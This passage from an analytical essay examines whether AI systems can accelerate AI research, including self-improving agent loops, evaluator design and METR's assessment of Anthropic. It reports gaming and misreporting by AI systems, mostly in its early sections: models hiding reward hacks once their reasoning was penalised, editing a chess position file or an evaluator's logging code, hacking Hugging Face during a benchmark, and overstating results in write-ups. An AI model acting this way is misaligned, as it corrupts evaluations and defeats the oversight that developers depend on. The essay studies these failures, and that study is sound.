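Google found evidence of this in a small training run where such a penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the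 model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but one small run with one comparison cannot establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### Scores that are the goal and scores that sample it

In chess, the rules that produce the score also define the goal, so a program that can only make legal moves cannot win without doing what its designers wanted. A language model with access to a computer may be able to cheat. In 2025 Palisade Research asked several models to beat a strong chess program, and some tried to win by editing the file that stored the position. Even without such access, a program that beats one set of opponents may lose to others. KataGo, for example, was superhuman and still lost to the loop attack.

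A test suite is a sample of the inputs that a program may receive. A program that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs has about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 randomly chosen tests, so if a single program passes, its error rate is probably below 1%. But if an automated search tries 1,000 programs with a 1% error rate, about seven will pass by luck, and the search would report success without having found a correct program.

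Testing the seven survivors on 500 new inputs would probably eliminate them all. A system that can read the tests can pass them without luck by writing a program that stores the expected answers.

### Protecting the evaluator

Hidden tests prevent this kind of copying. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini changed the tests for programming problems to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made models worse at the original problems, where the tests contain useful information. Hidden tests also lose their value if developers keep choosing the model versions that score best on them.

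Blocking known exploits gives less protection if models can find new ones. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that were trained on examples of exploits, then tested on 13 types they had not seen. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without being asked, one exploited the flaws in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%.

A formal proof covers every input, but the statement it proves may leave something out. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires a proof that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The developer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof therefore removes the risk of gaps in the tests, but the specification can still have gaps. The gap is easy to fix for sorting, but nobody knows how to write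 a complete specification for good legal advice.

Separate graders help if they make different mistakes. If two graders each miss 5% of bad answers, only 0.25% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 5% do when they miss the same ones. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found a shared weakness of this kind in language-model reviewers, which accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The researchers reduced it by training new reviewers to catch AI-written papers that the old ones had accepted.

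Iacob and colleagues' system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves its evaluators along with the agents they score. Each evaluator stays frozen while the agents compete, and a new one replaces it only if it does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking. The fixed examples stop the standard from drifting, but the researchers acknowledge that this also ties the standard to what those examples can measure.

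A model that grades itself without a fixed standard can develop in many different directions. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a 2-billion-parameter model choose its own rewards without any criteria. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one earned high rewards by announcing that its answer deserved full marks. This was a toy project with a small model, but it shows why the evaluator needs a standard that the model cannot change.

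An evaluator also has to be out of the system's reach, which is harder to ensure with more capable agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit the code that recorded the markers. Putting the evaluator on another computer does not help if the agent can break into that computer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Developers can also try to make models less inclined to cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, some of which measured reward hacking. That count does not measure how much reward hacking fell.

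Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. But Gray Swan warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents meet such chances many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 chances would cheat about eight times, and a self-improving system might keep exactly those eight results because they scored well.

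### When people disagree about the aim

People sometimes want different things, but the defences above assume that a right answer exists and that a better evaluator would come closer to it. Iacob and colleagues describe two programming benchmarks from 2026 that rank the leading models differently. GPT-5.5 scores higher on DeepSWE, where tasks are rewritten so that models cannot rely on memory. Claude scores higher on FrontierCode, which measures whether the code is good enough to merge into a project. Neither benchmark is necessarily wrong, because a company that wants a quick prototype has different aims from one that must maintain its code for ten years.

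Training on combined judgements can hide such disagreements. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A reward model trained on all their votes may favour short answers, and strong optimisation could then make nearly every answer short. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes selection in terms of how often each action earns a reward. These frequencies reflect the judgements of whoever does the selecting, but do not show who they were or what criteria they used.

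For answer length, the solution is to ask each user. That does not work when everyone must live with the same result, as with a map of electoral districts. Suppose three commissioners rank three maps as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

The commission prefers map A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Even a verifier that predicted every vote correctly would find no map that beats both others. If the commissioners agreed on another rule, such as making the districts as compact as possible, a computer could search for the best map under that rule. But each rule favours some maps over others, so the commissioners would probably disagree about the rule for the same reasons they disagreed about the maps.

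## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

An AI system that practises AI research has a clear score for only part of the work. It can measure how fast training code runs, a model's loss, and how many tasks an agent completes with a new scaffold. But there is no agreed score for choosing a question, recognising that an approach has failed, or judging whether a finding matters.

Some scores are also expensive to obtain. METR (2026) notes that a small language model can now train in under two minutes, but a developer may have to spend millions of dollars before learning how a new pretraining method affects a frontier model. Developers therefore try ideas on small models first, using the small model's loss as a proxy for the large one's.

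Agents can already beat people at tasks where checking the results is practical. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 hours on H100 chips to find the best mixture of training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, with the training code and tests fixed. The agent's mixture raised the overall score from 58.8% to 62.8%. Staff had arrived at the earlier mixture after more than 200,000 H100-hours of comparisons. The agent could build on what they had learned, so the difference in hours doesn't measure how much computing it saved.

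### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used the contest to compare what AI agents and people achieve for the same money. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same speed-up. The agent does better than the person only on smaller budgets.

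To estimate the human labor involved, METR asked two leading contributors how long six of their improvements had taken. They recalled about 140 hours of work for a total speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six agents then started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Both kept improving as they spent more, but each doubling of the budget added only about the same amount of improvement.

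The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of these two agents' ideas were good enough to merge, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. Its best idea, a faster way of loading the training data, was the kind of change human contributors often make.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Both fall below $200 if a 1% speed-up costs a person $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if it costs $10,000. METR's estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the published research that contributors drew on. The agents also spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips, but cheaper experiments would not have made the speed-ups much larger. A gain of 1.5% is also small in a contest that has made training more than 20 times faster.

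METR expects that the returns to spending on agents will eventually fall no faster than the returns to spending on people. People would then not overtake an agent at any budget, so the agent would have no expenditure horizon. If this were true across frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

Newer models have since done better on a similar contest, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the record, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Prime Intellect tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, among others, on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun focused on optimisers, the rules for updating a network's parameters. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally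 new method, and the components of the winning entries all resembled published ones.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can invent new methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Its researchers picked a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen SDPO to find a method that worked equally well. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

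Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already covered SDPO, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent methods.

The agents could measure how well each of their methods worked, so a missing score can't explain these failures. As with RLVR and AlphaEvolve, a score helps little until the system produces a good idea. But SDPO is only one invention, and the same models might have matched an easier one.

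### Research without a score

In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research where success is harder to define. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main questions, gave the questions to agents, and had the same researchers review the results. The agents had six days, $3,000 for language model use and additional computing for experiments. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help.

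In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent less than half their budget. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and a different scaffold had the same problems.

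The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents' automated reviewing tools had already found many of the same faults, so bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts. The agents were apparently better at recognising weak work than at repairing it. After a negative review, they usually added caveats to the paper instead of running a better experiment.

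The closest comparable test of newer models used problems from other sciences. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems, and 114 failed a check for honest reporting. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed that check, compared with six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. This suggests rapid improvement, but GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

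### A test for recursion

None of these agents changed itself. Even when a system does, a rising score isn't enough to show that it has become better at making improvements. Suppose a coding agent solves 20% of its test problems, then 30% after one round of self-editing and 50% after the next. The second gain may be twice as large only because the 30% agent had an obvious flaw that the original agent would have fixed just as well. Gains can also shrink while the agent becomes much better at making improvements, because an agent that already solves 95% of its problems has little room to raise its score.

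Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a *swap test* to separate these explanations. An experimenter gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of a system and the same budget, then compares the results on tasks neither improver has used. In the example, both improvers would start from the 20% agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that a longer record of one system's progress cannot replace this test if each version of the system appears only with its own improver.

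### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Eric Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2023, is one of the simplest designs:

1. People write an improver, a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of some other program and returns the one with the highest score.
2. They score the improver by how well the programs it returns do on a set of sample tasks.
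3. They run the improver on its own source code, using this score.
4. The new improver replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

STOP does not change the language model. With GPT-4, it found well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine good solutions. Zelikman and colleagues gave the original and self-improved versions the same tasks and initial solutions, as a swap test requires. On one logic problem not used during self-improvement, the original improver reached 21% and the self-improved one 75%. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the overall result mixed, because self-improvement did not help with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This is consistent with the finding that small models often cannot learn from their own judgements.

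Jenny Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete coding agent:

1. An archive starts with one agent, a language model with a few tools for reading and editing code.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, usually one that scores well or has few descendants.
3. The parent studies problems it failed to solve and edits its own code to create a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming problems.
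5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker versions of the agent lets the system return to an idea that helps only after later changes. One run lasted about two weeks, cost around $22,000, and raised the agent's score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

This design assumes that a better programmer will also be better at reprogramming itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the full system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits. This result supports letting the improver change, but the two runs soon had different agents to improve, so the comparison does not show how different improvers would do on the same agent.

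The Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers later found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so their system selects agents by their descendants' success. Another later system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the routine that proposes changes. Its developers tested whether an improved routine helped on new tasks, but they transferred the agent along with the routine, so the gain they saw could have come from either.

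Gains also shrink on unfamiliar problems. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a further successor, raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its changes, a gain of 42 percentage points. On two held-out benchmarks, it gained 10 and 13 points. Those gains are still substantial, but the 42-point figure alone would greatly overstate the improvement.

Some systems edit instructions and notes instead of code. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that studies a law firm's documents, attempts tasks and records what it learns. On held-out tasks, the share it completed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The system also reads its notes on earlier rounds of learning, which could make it better at learning, but these figures measure only its performance on legal work.

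### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, come closer to automating AI research itself. Their system, AIDE², belongs to the company Weco AI. In it, one research agent rewrites another:

1. The inner agent tries to improve programs for machine learning, for programming contests and for running other AI agents. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars.
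2. It can see a public score while it works. At the end, a private score on hidden data measures the solution it chose, and the average private score is the agent's grade.
3. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one.
4. If the rewritten version gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to rewrite next.

The inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them raised the best grade, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which humans had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

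The original inner agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites. It also gives the language model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. The summaries made prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which left more of the budget for new attempts. A new rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck had no effect, because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

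Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

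The final agent beat the original on all four tests. Its lead over the production agent is less certain. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference is about what chance would produce, and the weather result comes from three runs on one task. The lead on ALE-Bench is clear, but the production agent did no better there than the simplified agent that AIDE² started from, so it was not a hard baseline to beat.

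These results are better evidence of progress than the number of accepted rewrites, because noise alone can produce a series of record scores. If no rewrite is better than the original and the errors in the scores are independent, the first rewrite still has a 1/2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1/3 chance of setting a new record, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that 99 such rewrites would yield 4.2 accepted changes on average. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The count is therefore almost no evidence of progress, but a gain of 254 points on unfamiliar contest problems is hard to attribute to noise.

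The final scaffold also worked with stronger models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 using the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 using the original one. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffold, so some of the improvements may only compensate for weaknesses that stronger models don't have.

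The outer agent stayed the same for all eight days, so none of the inner agent's new abilities helped to produce the next rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether they could in what they call an *ignition test*. They took the best version from the first 50 steps and had two outer agents try to improve it, a copy of that version and the production agent that had created it. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the copy and 0.782 for the production agent. The copy's runs reached their final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent's, but individual runs varied too much to establish a difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

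The new agent had scored higher than the production agent on all four held-out benchmarks, though the margin on one was negligible. If skill at research tasks carried over fully to improving research agents, one might have expected a visible advantage, although a small one could easily have gone undetected in three runs.

### The audit of 114 studies

Most papers that claim a better improver don't run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement. They found 114 that had built and tested an improvement loop, and 90 of these describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Among the 90:

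- 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes;
- 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and tested each result independently;
- 26 papers claimed that the improver itself had become better.

Of those 26 papers, 23 reported some related comparison, and the proposed system did better in 22 of them. But only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. Three others used the same starting point without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers did.

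The percentages for the 90 papers are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and when it disagreed with a human reader on a random sample, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Among the sampled papers that describe their own systems as recursive, the corrected figures were 45% for independent test tasks and 14% for repeated runs. The count of four is more reliable because a person separately checked the comparisons between improvers.

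Two of the four are STOP and MetaRSI, the system that Tan and colleagues presented with their census of improvement loops. They improved one copy of a system with the original improver and an identical copy with an updated improver. On the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is direct evidence that a system's improver can get better, at least on programming and science problems with checkable answers.

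Results from the other two, Sivia and MASS, also favoured the later improver. The evidence from MASS is weaker because the same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. MASS's scores rose when models judged the answers but stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

Even a successful swap test covers only one step. An improver that adds 7.2 points instead of 4.9 might produce a successor that adds 7.3, and the gains would soon level off. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that each improver's advantage over the last was growing. They would also have to count all the resources used, including those for failed proposals and human repairs, since a better improver that takes ten times the resources to produce may not speed up research.

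## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies run a loop of this kind all the time, because staff use each new model to help build the next one. But no company tests how far the same staff would have got with last year's model, given the same chips and starting point. The evidence comes instead from records of how fast models improve and measurements of how people work with AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

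The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two or three full-time employees. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

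METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Such an index uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

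The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's estimate is higher because it adds newer models that Anthropic had not released. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

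The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version, which also fitted the points quite well, had a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump could come from a single advance that the company cannot repeat. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains in Mythos Preview, the first of these models, to human research rather than AI assistance.

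METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic gave it figures for training compute in many areas of its work. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth could help explain the change. Causes other than AI's help remain possible, such as a larger staff or a successful line of human research. Progress also sped up around 2024 without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that this acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

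METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace exactly doubled, the other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. The 80% figure is a judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison, and METR could not publish most of what it was based on.

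AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, though some described "signs of life" that suggest it will soon have a larger autonomous role. The findings support what Clark calls the prosaic version of recursive self-improvement, in which an organisation speeds up, but not the maximalist one, in which an AI designs its own successor.

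METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because AECI consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. METR lists this as one reason the estimate may overstate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate may also understate the acceleration, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would halt progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information.

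### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

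Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement, and METR disclosed several facts relevant to that judgement. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

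In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR compared the public and private versions of that report with other internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

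### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tracks the progress of its base models mainly by their pretraining loss. In November 2026 it published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

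In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on it. The acceleration is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

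The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 soon after GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz points out that little then changed for almost three years, and GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4. A company that had spread the same total improvement evenly over the period would show no acceleration.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only "in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, gives a similar but more detailed explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so ideas and computing power accumulated. Once OpenAI solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research in a few months. The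 timing fits. If this explanation is right, the fast rate should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is becoming the main cause, the rate should hold or rise.

Several doubts concern the measurement itself:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the record does not correct for the change, it may hide some progress in the flat years.
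- The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact.
- Part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how large that part is. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach this floor, even if each small gain then matters more.
- Loss does not reflect what happens after pretraining.

The last of these matters most. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI also developed reasoning models during its three flat years. Loss and benchmark indexes can therefore accelerate at different times, and neither fully measures progress.

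Other companies have begun to publish comparable figures. Microsoft tested a base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time.

Pretraining loss records progress and also gives AI research a clear objective. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, described the resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the loss, models with a lower loss are better, and better models are better at having clever ideas. The forecast about clear objectives should hold for pretraining loss if it holds anywhere in AI research.

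Loss clearly has three of Wei's five properties, namely agreed truth, low noise and a graded reward. It lacks the other two, speed and scale, for frontier models because each measurement requires training a new model. Loss is also a proxy, so a company could lower its loss on OpenAI's code by training on more code of the same style, without making the model better at anything else.

### From more code to more research

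Anthropic's figures on code are more widely quoted than either of these records. The share of the company's merged code written by Claude rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. According to The Decoder, leadership puts the share above 90% when it includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before they used coding agents, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

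The share of code written by Claude is a poor measure of speed. If an engineer dictates to Claude exactly what they would have typed, Claude's share is 100% and the engineer may save almost no time. The total amount of code is a better measure, but code can be longer or worse than it used to be. METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic counts only merged code, which avoids the worst of this problem, but reviewers may have become less strict as the volume grew.

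Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a project takes three weeks of coding, three of running experiments, and four of choosing what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 7.3 weeks instead of ten, so research is only about 1.4 times as fast. One of Anthropic's internal tests likewise covers only part of research, since it measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that this speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's research became 17 times as fast in that year.

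*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is one part of research labour, and labour is one input to better algorithms, along with computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and spending on data.

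METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise in code nevertheless implies a large gain. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their code, even if coding took no time. Anthropic's staff have far more than doubled theirs, so they must find the additional code worth having. In one standard economic model, output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

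Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and output only doubles. If code contributes a quarter of the value of research instead of half, the eightfold increase multiplies output by about 1.7. Even a correct figure for individual researchers would not apply to the whole company, because researchers share chips for their experiments.

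### What staff report

People who use AI give higher estimates than most of these calculations. Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026 and polled staff informally on Slack in October. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers more broadly. The typical answers were:

| Respondents | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview | 4 times |
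| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| Technical workers, spring 2026 | Speed of work | 3 times |
| Technical workers, spring 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |

The last two rows come from the same people, so speed and value are clearly different quantities. Suppose a researcher spends one hour a day making charts and seven on other work, and AI makes charts ten times as fast. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.13. But charts now take so little time that the researcher makes ten times as many. Without AI, the new day's work would take 17 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 2.1. The value of the day's work has risen by a factor between these two, because the researcher did not think the extra charts were worth the time they would have taken without AI. A survey respondent may have any of these three figures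 in mind.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that the fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. The post considers this very unlikely. Anthropic also thought the true figure was somewhat lower than four. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and treated the October polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered the polls with little effort, and one employee's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

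Records of actual use suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, examines data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. The tasks AI completes there are messier and much shorter than those on METR's time-horizon chart. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart's trend predicts. This fits METR's caution about extending its result beyond well-specified tasks. But Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, so progress on vaguer work is not uniformly slow.

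### Randomised trials of developers

A randomised trial avoids the guesswork in self-reports. METR ran one from February to June 2025, randomly assigning whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, which later models have far surpassed, but it remains the clearest evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

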